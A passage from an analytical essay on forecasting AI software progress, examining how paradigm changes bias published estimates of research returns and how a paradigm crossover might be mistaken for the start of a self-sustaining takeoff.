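The estimate of 0.48 for the ageing paradigm is wrong only as an estimate of r across many paradigms, which is 0.8 when a crossover restores δ each time. If δ falls because progress has used up the paradigm's ideas, 0.48 correctly measures the returns to further research within that paradigm. Researchers there face an exponent of β + φ = 1.04, and 0.5/1.04 = 0.48. A forecast has to choose between the two values of r.

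If research effort produces successors, the average over many paradigms is the right choice for long horizons. More research then brings the next crossover forward as well as improving the current paradigm, so leaving out the crossovers would leave out part of the return. For short horizons, the value within the current paradigm is a better guide until the next successor arrives. Horizon length here means the amount of research done, not the number of years. In the cycle above, research input doubles between six and seven times from one crossover to the next. A forecast that covers only one or two doublings should therefore not assume a new paradigm, while one that covers twenty should include several if past patterns hold.

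If growing hardware produces the successor paradigms, the average across paradigms is too high for a world with fixed computing power. Larger computers may make previously impractical methods work, and each new scale may offer easy improvements that nobody has yet looked for. In the example, the historical average would be r = 0.8. But once computing power stopped growing, δ would decline without recovering, and r would fall to 0.48. If research produced half of each recovery in δ and hardware the other half, r would be 0.64.

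The difference matters most when the historical average is above 1. Suppose β is 0.42 instead of 0.625, so that r is 1.2 across paradigms. With the same ageing of 0.1 log units a year, r within a paradigm is 0.72. Two forecasters could then agree on every data point but disagree about the effect of automation. One who believes that research creates new paradigms would expect software progress to accelerate, while one who believes that hardware creates them would expect it to slow at fixed compute.

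Several sources give hardware a large role in AI progress. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a simple economic model to quantify the idea that Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has been the main driver of that progress. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, and suggests that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that existing estimates of r come from a period when compute grew rapidly. They expect this to bias the estimates upward for a world where compute is fixed or grows slowly, since some gains, like the Transformer's, depend on scale.

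Tadepalli's breakdown of the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues shows how much may depend on scale. Efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes independent of scale contributed only a factor of 2.6, or 0.09 log units a year. When computing power stops growing, methods that work well on today's large clusters keep their advantage there, but that advantage stops growing. Researchers also stop discovering methods that only work on clusters larger than any yet built.

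That further growth raises measured efficiency even when nobody invents anything, so it can bias the estimate of r even without a new paradigm. Suppose it adds 0.2 log units a year to the 0.4 that comes from research, without making the next discovery harder. The simple ratio is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, although the true r is 0.8. If compute were held fixed, the extra 0.2 would disappear.

The case for research as the source of new paradigms is harder to quantify. Chan and colleagues list ways researchers might get around a compute shortage, including extrapolating better from small experiments, shifting to approaches that need less compute, and making algorithmic progress that requires no experiments. If cheap AI labour made such work abundant, it might produce successors that past researchers had no reason to look for, and the historical average could even be too low. Forethought allows for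 this when it argues that automated research won't make a year of AI progress 30 times faster "absent a major paradigm shift".

Research and computing power have grown together, so no existing data set shows how often paradigms would change if only research grew. Based on the evidence on scale, historical averages probably overstate r at fixed compute, but that evidence is not enough to estimate by how much. Forecasters would do better to report two values of r instead of one, the first assuming that new paradigms arrive as they have in the past and the second assuming that none arrive.

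The table lists the errors from the worked example. The true r is 0.8 in every row except the last, where it rises to 1.25 at the break.

| What happens | Years in the window | Estimate of r | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Any | 0.80 | 0 |
| δ rises 2.5-fold | First year after | 1.72 | +0.92 |
| δ rises 2.5-fold | First two years after | 1.54 | +0.74 |
| δ rises 2.5-fold | Third and fourth years after | 1.12 | +0.32 |
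| δ rises 2.5-fold | First ten years after | 1.08 | +0.28 |
| δ rises 2.5-fold | Four before and two after | 1.05 | +0.25 |
| δ rises 2.5-fold | Ten before and ten after | 0.94 | +0.14 |
| δ falls 10% a year | Any, once growth has settled | 0.48 | −0.32 |
| δ falls 10% a year and recovers at each crossover | One full cycle | 0.80 | 0 |
| A doubles, δ unchanged | First two years after | 0.56 | −0.24 |
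| A doubles, δ unchanged | Four before and two after | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Half of research moves to a successor below the frontier | Four years before the crossover | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| β falls to 0.4, so r rises to 1.25 | First two years after | 0.87 | −0.38 |

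## How exposed are the published estimates?

Most estimates of r in the takeoff debate use data that begin just after a new paradigm took over or that include a change of paradigm. None of the main estimates allows research productivity to have different values before and after a break. Many of their central values lie between 0.8 and 1.9, close enough to 1 that a plausible correction could move them across it.

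### The first estimates

Erdil and colleagues published the first set for software in 2024. They added random shocks to the law of motion:

dA/A = δ·A^(−β)·E^λ dt + σ·A^(−β/2)·E^(λ/2) dW

The first term is the law over a short time dt. In the second, dW is a random shock with a bell-shaped distribution, and σ sets its typical size. More research input brings both more progress and larger random shocks, as if time ran faster. The constants δ, λ and β keep the same values throughout the data.

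Only computer chess had a detailed record. The team had 255 readings of Stockfish's strength from 2013 to 2024 and converted the gains into equivalent savings of computing power. It measured research input by counting the tests that Stockfish's developers ran on proposed changes. Stockfish's strength leapt with the neural network in 2020, so the team replaced the bell-shaped distribution of shocks with one that allows rare, very large gains. Leaps like that were still uncommon in histories simulated from the fitted model. The fitted r of 0.83 comes from λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48.

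The neural network method came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so the count of Stockfish tests leaves out the research behind it. It is therefore reasonable to treat the leap as luck when measuring the returns to Stockfish's own testing, but doing so helps little in predicting how often such methods will come from outside.

The team had only one average growth rate for each of four other domains. It started with broad assumptions, under which r had a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. It chose these so that steady exponential growth was the typical outcome, then updated them on the one growth rate. The resulting medians are mostly close to the simple ratio of growth rates. In computer vision, for example, the median is 1.44 and the ratio is 1.45, so any bias in the ratio passes almost entirely into the estimate.

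| Domain | Years | Efficiency growth | r | Interval | New main method within the period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Yes, neural networks in 2020 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Doubles every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Partly, Transformers from 2020 |
| Reinforcement learning (Atari games) | 2015–2019 | Doubles every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | No |
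| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | Doubles every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | No |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Doubles every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | No |

The chess interval is a 95% range that Tadepalli derived from the published standard error of 0.15, and the others are 90% ranges. In the four domains other than chess, research input is the number of people publishing papers on the subject. The model for these domains has no jumps, so it allows even less for a break than the chess model does.

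The highest estimate, a two-year doubling time for SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions), has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred it rather than measuring it, combining another team's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law. An estimate made this way could not show even a large kink.

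Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the other four because the chess data are the best. The chess estimate is also the only one below 1.

### Where the records begin

A record with no change of method can still be biased if it starts when the method is new. The vision data begin in 2012, the year AlexNet, a deep neural network, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers started to abandon hand-designed methods. The Atari data begin in 2015, when DeepMind published its deep Q-network, which learned the games from screen pixels. The SAT data begin a year after the arrival of clause learning, which lets a solver learn from its dead ends and still dominates the field.

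These three records therefore start in the fast early years of a paradigm and stop before its late years, so by the argument of the previous section, their estimates of r should be too high. By contrast, the two main families of algorithms for linear programming, a standard method for allocating resources, date from 1947 and 1984, so both were mature by 1998. Linear programming also has the lowest r of the four domains, which fits the expected bias. But four domains are too few to establish a pattern, and linear programming may simply be harder to improve.

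### Newer estimates

Ho and Whitfill revised the estimates in 2025 with the same statistical method. Their r for vision is 1.26, with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and the interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. They also estimated r for language models, measuring research input by papers on language processing and deep learning, and found 1.89, with an interval from 1.07 to 3.21.

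Chan and colleagues averaged the exponents across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculated how fast progress would speed up after full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. Each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last, and the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The result is very sensitive to r, even above the threshold. With the same λ but r lowered from 1.39 to 1.1, the tenfold speed-up would take 26 doublings instead of 9, and about four years instead of a year and a half.

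A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another more than they duplicated one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to the shortage of data. If the true λ is lower, the distortion from a kink also lasts longer.

Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. In log units, its spending on computing grew by 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85. They gave computing a weight of about two thirds in research input, judging by its share of the research budget, and assumed that efficiency grew by 1.1 a year. That gives

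r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This figure is λ/β for labour and computing together. If compute is held fixed, only labour counts, with a weight of one third. That cuts the figure to about 0.32 and the language-model estimate from 1.89 to about 0.6. The choice of inputs can therefore affect the estimates more than the choice of years.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, uses different figures and gives about a 50% chance that software progress could sustain itself. He estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while research labour doubles and hardware grows fourfold. He counts the doubling of labour as a 1.6-fold gain, to allow for duplicated work. Dividing growth in algorithms by growth in labour alone gives an r between 1.6 and 2.0. If hardware is given half the weight, the figure that applies at fixed compute falls to between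 0.5 and 0.7. Greenblatt considers how to weight labour and hardware the key question. He also thinks that algorithms have been contributing a growing share of AI progress, which a recent rise in research productivity could explain.

The newest estimate, Tadepalli's, separates two things that r usually combines: efficiency, the research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. In his model, an explosion requires returns above 1 on both. He estimates the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about the growth of efficiency contributed more to the spread of outcomes than all the other inputs combined.

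Reasoning models affect both the efficiency and the capability estimates. For efficiency, Tadepalli's main measure is the decline in computing power needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions released in late 2023. The measure's short record therefore covers the period when reasoning models arrived. On its own, this measure gives efficiency growth of 1.17 log units a year and an r of 1.36. Tadepalli pools it with three older types of training-based estimate, which lowers growth to 0.92. For capability, he uses the fast trend in METR's time horizons since 2023. Using the slower trend over the whole record would lower the return on capability from 3.45 to 2.3, still well above 1.

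### Forethought's chain of adjustments

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collected efficiency trends from several fields and gave most weight to language models. Their training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, and the cost of running a model of given ability had halved about every four, so the paper uses six months for both. Tadepalli summarises its range for r as 1 to 4. The faster trends the paper cites include doubling times of four and six months for machine translation. These compare older recurrent networks with the first Transformer, so they measure the jump between paradigms rather than the pace within either.

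Forethought's later model of a software explosion started from the vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusted it in five steps.

| Adjustment | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
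| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and Forethought describes some of its numbers as guesswork. The doubling in the first step, for example, is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. A separate calculation that ignores gains in capability gives an r between 1 and 2.

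The hardware step comes closest to a correction for kinks, because it removes the easy improvements that each new scale of computing offers. Forethought estimated the size of these improvements by comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI's method gives a doubling time of 9 months, and OpenAI's gives 16 months. OpenAI measured only the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which new hardware scales affect less.

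The ratio of 9 to 16 is a rough guide at best. OpenAI's data stop in 2019 and Epoch AI's run to 2022, so part of the gap could come from faster progress after 2019 or from the difference in method. The fixed level, which AlexNet reached in 2012, is also low, so improvements that matter only for much better models would not show up there.

The last step assumes that software can improve by about ten orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and that r falls linearly to zero over that range. Starting from 1.7, r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement, so about three such improvements by 2030 lower it by 0.5. This treats all of software as a single paradigm whose returns decline, with no successors to restore them.

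### How much progress depended on bigger computers

The retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence on scale than a comparison of published results. They replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time: the activation function, the encoding of word positions, the normalisation that keeps internal signals in range, the schedule that sets the size of each training step, and the optimiser that carries out the steps. Each improvement saved less than half the computing power, and several saved almost none.

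The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains over an LSTM baseline predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. Estimates that multiply such gains can therefore overstate progress.

None of this comes near the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that an earlier analysis of published models found between 2012 and 2023. To explain the rest, the team extended its scaling trends for LSTMs and Transformers to the computing budgets of 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted from 2022, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that do not depend on scale contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,360, half the total in an earlier version of the paper. The remaining factor of 6.5 may come from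 better data, smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its scaling exponent is larger, rising from about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets to 352-fold at 2023 budgets. For a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by current standards, all algorithmic progress since 2012 may amount to only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware over a similar period. The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, and the LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning. But scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gains when the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

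These results give a rough range for r at fixed compute. The smallest correction removes only gains that needed no new idea. Between 2017 and 2023, the Transformer's advantage grew by a factor of about 4.6 because budgets grew, which is 19% of the total gain on a log scale. (This split is approximate because the two figures compare LSTMs with slightly different Transformers.) Taking 19% off the language-model estimate lowers it from 1.89 to 1.5. At the other extreme, if every scale-dependent improvement disappeared at fixed compute, 12% of the gain would remain and r would be about 0.2. Forethought's correction factor of 9/16 gives an intermediate value of 1.1.

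The lower extreme is too pessimistic for a company that already owns a very large cluster, because it would lose only the gains from further growth. A reduction of 20% to 50% therefore seems more reasonable than one of 90%, although experiments on models this small cannot establish the figure.

### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that better statistical analysis of existing data will not settle the value of r. They point to gaps in the measurements of research and efficiency, and they also object to the law of motion itself. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them would produce any amount of progress almost at once.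 In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

Several experiments have been proposed. One would vary training data and algorithms separately, to find out how much of the progress credited to software comes from better data. Another would give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. A third would test whether methods developed in small training runs also work in large ones, though few organisations can afford to run this test at frontier scale.

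The budget experiment matters because its result could make r irrelevant. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research as a combination of computing power and thinking, where σ measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, abundant AI labour can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, and no value of λ/β can produce an explosion. Their data point to a σ above 1 if experiments can stay small, but well below 1 if important experiments must grow with the largest models.

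*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about what such experiments could show in the next year or two. AI systems that can do only part of the research will run into diminishing returns even if a fully capable system would not, so results from these partial systems might not apply to a fully capable one.

An experiment that lasts weeks or months is also unlikely to capture a kink, because a successor paradigm is unlikely to arrive in that time. It measures returns within the current paradigm, and if its budgets are small, it misses methods that help only at scale. Such trials could still determine λ, β and the role of computing power within a paradigm, which would show how much of the historical record is left for changes of paradigm to explain. Retraining old designs, as Gundlach and colleagues did, is a direct way to study that remainder, but nobody has yet done this for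 reasoning models at frontier scale.

### Would allowing for kinks move the estimates across 1?

Several estimates cross the threshold or land on it, and not all of them move down.

| Estimate | Published r | Correction | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, 2012–2022 | 1.26 | Remove a 2.5-fold kink at the start | 1.0–1.1 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 1.89 | Remove a 60-fold gain from Transformers | 1.1 |
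| Language models, using the 3,360-fold total | 1.5 (rescaled) | Remove a 352-fold gain from Transformers | 0.4 |
| OpenAI, 2022–2025 | 0.96 | Add a tenfold gain from reasoning models | 1.6 |
| Forethought's final value | 1.2 | Leave out improvements after pretraining | 0.8 |

These corrections are approximate because they treat each estimate as a simple ratio of growth rates. The vision row assumes that research became 2.5 times as productive when deep learning took over. Its lower value is for β = 0.5 and its higher value is for β = 1. Nobody has measured the slope ratio, assumed here to be 2.5, and a larger one would take r below 1.

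The two language-model rows show how much an estimate can depend on a single event, the introduction of Transformers. In the earlier analysis that found the 22,000-fold gain, Transformers account for a factor of 60, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to them, out of a smaller total. Removing the whole Transformer gain gives the returns within one paradigm. That removes too much for a forecast over many paradigms, since one change of that size in 11 years may be typical.

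The OpenAI estimate moves the other way because its efficiency figure covers only training efficiency and leaves out the period's main innovation, reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though they use more computing per answer. Spread over three years, that adds 0.77 log units a year to the growth of efficiency. This raises the OpenAI estimate above 1 only if computing power keeps growing. At fixed compute, where labour has a weight of one third, the OpenAI estimate rises from 0.32 to 0.54.

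In Forethought's chain, the gains from reasoning are part of the factor of 1.45 for improvements after pretraining. Leaving out that factor understates future returns if such improvements continue, but including it overstates them if the improvements were mostly a one-time gain from a neglected method.

The uncertainty in the chess estimate and in Tadepalli's is larger than their distance from the threshold. The chess estimate would have to rise by 0.17 to reach the threshold, which is only slightly more than its standard error. Tadepalli's return on efficiency would fall to 1 if efficiency had grown by 0.86 log units a year instead of 0.92.

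Most of the published intervals already included 1, so kinks make those estimates more uncertain but don't overturn a finding. The language-model estimate is the exception, because it is the only AI estimate whose interval lies entirely above 1. Its data also contain the largest paradigm change measured in the field.

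## Could a crossover look like the start of a takeoff?

A crossover could look like the start of a takeoff for a year or two, and sometimes longer. Both raise the frontier's slope, and a crossover can also look like a jump in level even when both paradigms' curves are continuous. Later, a self-sustaining takeoff keeps speeding up, whereas the boost from a new paradigm usually fades as long as people do the research. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so an observer can't use them to predict which will happen.

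### Jumps, kinks and accelerations

An abrupt advance can show up in a record as a level jump, a kink, or a slope that keeps rising for years. The printing press mainly produced a kink. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the press was invented. The size of British warships instead grew faster and faster until the 1860s, along a curve that, if extended, would have reached infinity later that decade.

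A self-sustaining takeoff needs g, the growth rate of software efficiency, to keep rising. On a logarithmic axis, g is the slope of the efficiency curve, so exponential growth at a constant g is a straight line. On an ordinary axis, the same growth bends upward. If g stays constant after a kink, efficiency grows faster than before, but its growth rate is no longer rising.

### The large jumps in history

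AI Impacts (2019) measures level jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Researchers extend the earlier trend in the best known results to work out how many years the newest gain would have taken at the old pace, then subtract the years that actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

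*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends and calls a discontinuity moderate if it was at least 10 years ahead of trend and large if it was at least 100 years ahead. It counts either as robust only if a researcher judged it a clear break from a well-established trend. It reports that ten events caused large robust discontinuities and five caused moderate robust ones. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but those trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

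| Event | Record | Jump in years | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of pyramid building |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | First cable had failed |
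| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 | Unusual military aim |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New design theory, valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New source of energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
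| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied contained a large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a third is an upper bound on how common such jumps are in other trends. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, jumped by even ten years of progress at the previous rate, although the image recognition record before AlexNet covered only two years.

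Most of the ten jumps came from a new technology taking over a record, but some had little to do with technical progress. The Paris Gun, for example, was used to frighten the people of Paris and fired shells about 25 miles high, with less accuracy and a smaller payload. Grace suggests such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone had a reason to build it.

Jumps and kinks also tend to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new materials and by 5.7 degrees a year after them. One year at the new pace would put the record only about 13 years ahead of the old trend, so the 140-year discontinuity was a jump as well as the start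 of a steeper slope.

### How a continuous crossover registers as a jump

Nobody sees the frontier continuously, because it appears in the data only when somebody releases or tests a system. Suppose the last record under the old paradigm comes a years before the crossover and the first under the new one comes b years after it. If R is the slope ratio, the gain between them is worth a + R·b years at the old pace. Subtracting the a + b years that passed leaves a discontinuity of

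(R − 1) · b

The size of the apparent jump therefore depends on the slope ratio and on how long the successor has led before anyone records it.

In the example with two logistic curves, the frontier is continuous and the slope ratio is 6.1. If one release falls exactly at the crossover and the next comes half a year later, the record rises by about 1.25 points. That rise equals three years of progress at the earlier rate and counts as a discontinuity of about 2.6 years. If the releases were two years apart, the discontinuity would be nearly ten years, just short of AI Impacts' threshold. With the slope ratio of 91 from the land speed record, a gap of about six weeks between releases would be enough to reach the threshold.

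The land speed record also shows how much finding a discontinuity depends on the assumed trend. AI Impacts finds no discontinuity of ten years or more when it draws one straight line through the whole history, but finds four, of between 12 and 25 years, when it treats the history as several lines. Two of those came from early jet cars, though neither came from the first one.

Secrecy has the same effect as infrequent releases. If a developer keeps a successor private for the first year after it takes the lead, b is one year, and outsiders see a jump where the developer's staff saw a kink. Public results then improve at the successor's ordinary rate, but measuring progress over a short window around the release makes that rate look much higher than it is.

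A technology also can't be counted on some measures until it is far ahead. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aircraft lacked the range until 1919, and by then they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record of crossing speeds shows sixteen years of gradual improvement as a single jump.

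Missiles could not have raised the record for Atlantic crossing speed gradually. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its launch speed, and Grace estimates that crossing the ocean takes about 7,000 knots. Before missiles, the fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record flew at 288 knots. Grace notes that someone tracking rocket speeds separately could have predicted the jump. An AI test that gives credit only for finished projects has a similar threshold, because a system that reliably completes nine tenths of every project scores zero.

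The 2024 jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index was small by AI Impacts' standard. When o1-preview came out, Epoch AI's trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old pace of 6.4 points a year. But AI Impacts' ten-year threshold suits slow-moving technologies better than AI. Even if a system as capable as the best models of October 2026 had appeared the day after GPT-4, the jump would have been only about six years of progress at the old pace.

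### Does a slightly worse version always come first?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI first, and expected that version to transform the world already. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one.

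Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this argument in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of a sudden takeoff, agreed that precursors nearly always exist but denied that their effects are almost as large. For example, the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so, but it produced far less power then than it did once the reaction sustained itself. He also pointed out that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans build spacecraft.

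Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas AI developers work directly on making their systems useful. He expects smooth progress in whatever people try hardest to improve, and abrupt changes mainly elsewhere. AI Impacts' data give this some support. Trends in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends.

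Christiano's view allows for kinks. In the debate he said that a new competitor that improves faster can produce very large gains. How abrupt those gains look depends on whether people adopt the competitor when it is still slightly worse than its predecessor or only when it is much better, and he bet on the former. In the formula for apparent jumps, this is a bet that b will be close to zero.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts nearly the opposite. He expects language models to fall short of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field) and a new paradigm, closer to how the human brain works, to reach it. He thinks that paradigm might go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent with between zero and 30 person-years of research, in at most about two years. This might even happen within a single training run.

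Byrnes's main reason is his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain has and language models lack, so little work would remain once researchers found it. He adds that language models became useful early because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself. Most of the work would therefore go into getting such a system to do anything impressive, and it would need little more to surpass people. The new paradigm would also get little attention or money until it could do something language models cannot, so the public might not notice it until it was very close to superintelligence.

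This steep rise would not require AI to do any of the research. Byrnes thinks automated research could shorten the transition, but he expects the transition to be fast even without it because improvements would be easy to find. In the law of motion, that means a very high research productivity, δ. The scenario is therefore an extremely steep crossover, though Byrnes calls it a takeoff.

A continuous frontier is compatible with both Christiano's view and Byrnes's. The slope must rise at a crossover, but the proof puts no upper limit on the new slope. In the two-logistic example, the successor reaches 90% of the crossover height about four and a half months before it takes the lead. If it developed a hundred times as fast but crossed at the same height, it would reach 90% only a day and a third before taking the lead. A slightly worse version comes first in both cases, but in the second nobody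 has time to use it.

Christiano can rule out Byrnes's scenario only if something limits how fast a successor can improve. He expects heavy investment to do this, because large laboratories will already have made the easy improvements. Critics of Byrnes add that developers could combine an early version of the new paradigm with language models, and could run inefficient versions on very large computers long before anyone found an efficient one. Either would give the frontier more intermediate steps. Byrnes replies that the rise would be gradual only if a specific bottleneck allowed an impressive system but held back superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot see what that bottleneck would be.

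The historical record supports Christiano's view that such sudden gains are rare. Byrnes concedes that a very profitable technology rarely arrives suddenly when people could have built it many years earlier. His examples of ideas that came late include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. But the record does not set a limit on how steep a gain can be, and the nuclear case shows that an exception can be enormous.

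Byrnes also expects language models to help find the next paradigm only as research tools, much as search engines do. If the models find it themselves, the crossover will also result from feedback.

### What feedback does to growth

When AI does the research and computing power stays fixed at c, the law of motion reads g = δ·c^λ·A^(λ−β). With δ constant, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

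(dg/dt) / g = (λ − β) · g

and therefore

dg/dt = (λ − β) · g²

The square appears because faster growth raises efficiency sooner, and each gain in efficiency then changes the growth rate again. Starting from a growth rate of g₀, the solution is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β)·g₀·t)

If r is below 1, λ − β is negative and growth decays toward zero. If r is exactly 1, growth stays constant. If r is above 1, the denominator reaches zero and growth diverges after

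1 / ((λ − β) · g₀) years

The table starts each case at a growth rate of 1 a year, which means that efficiency multiplies by 2.72 annually.

| Years from start | λ − β = −0.1 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

With λ − β at 0.1, growth diverges after ten years but rises by only a quarter in the first two years. It takes five years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Christiano described the same pattern in the debate with Yudkowsky, suggesting that AI might double the speed of AI research, double it again in six months, and then again in three months.

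Yudkowsky compared the start of self-improvement to the threshold in a reactor, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different outcomes. The returns parameter r has a similar threshold at 1, but its effects can take much longer to appear. A thousand generations of neutrons can pass in a reactor within minutes, whereas if β is 0.5 and r is 1.001, growth that starts at a rate of 1 per year takes 2,000 years to diverge. AI progress would therefore look the same with r just above or just below 1 over any period that matters to a forecaster.

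A takeoff can also begin with a sharp kink. Forethought distinguishes the initial speed-up, when AI first replaces human researchers, from any later acceleration. It estimates that if a company replaced each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If the replacement happened quickly, the frontier would kink upward even with r below 1. Growth would then decline, as it does after a crossover under human research.

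Introducing AI into research more gradually would hide this kink. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a path on which early AI systems speed up research a little, later ones speed it up more, and systems near human level do most of the research, so automation bends the performance curve smoothly. A new paradigm would then explain an abrupt change better than feedback from automated research would, although a single insight that suddenly made AI a capable researcher would involve both.

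A crossover can speed up a takeoff that is already under way. Suppose growth is 1 a year and would diverge in ten years. If a new paradigm doubles research productivity, growth rises to 2 a year and diverges in five years. In general, if a crossover multiplies growth by R and leaves the exponents unchanged, everything that follows happens R times as fast. If λ − β is −0.1, there is no takeoff. Growth of 2 a year falls back to 1 in five years, and a larger kink makes the decline faster.

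A new paradigm can cause a takeoff by raising r above 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β falls from 0.625 to 0.4. Then λ − β rises from −0.125 to 0.1, and growth that would have decayed will eventually diverge. The successor could also cause a takeoff by being the first system able to do research, which would start the loop. In that case r might have been above 1 for years, but that could not matter while people supplied the labour.

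A crossover that lifts r past 1 may be hard to notice. If growth is 0.4 a year and does not jump at the break, it rises to only 0.43 after two years, compared with 0.36 if β had stayed the same. Divergence would be 25 years away. Doubling δ without changing r would look far more dramatic on a chart of recent models, but it could not produce a self-sustaining takeoff.

### Telling the two apart

Several kinds of evidence could help an observer tell a crossover from a takeoff.

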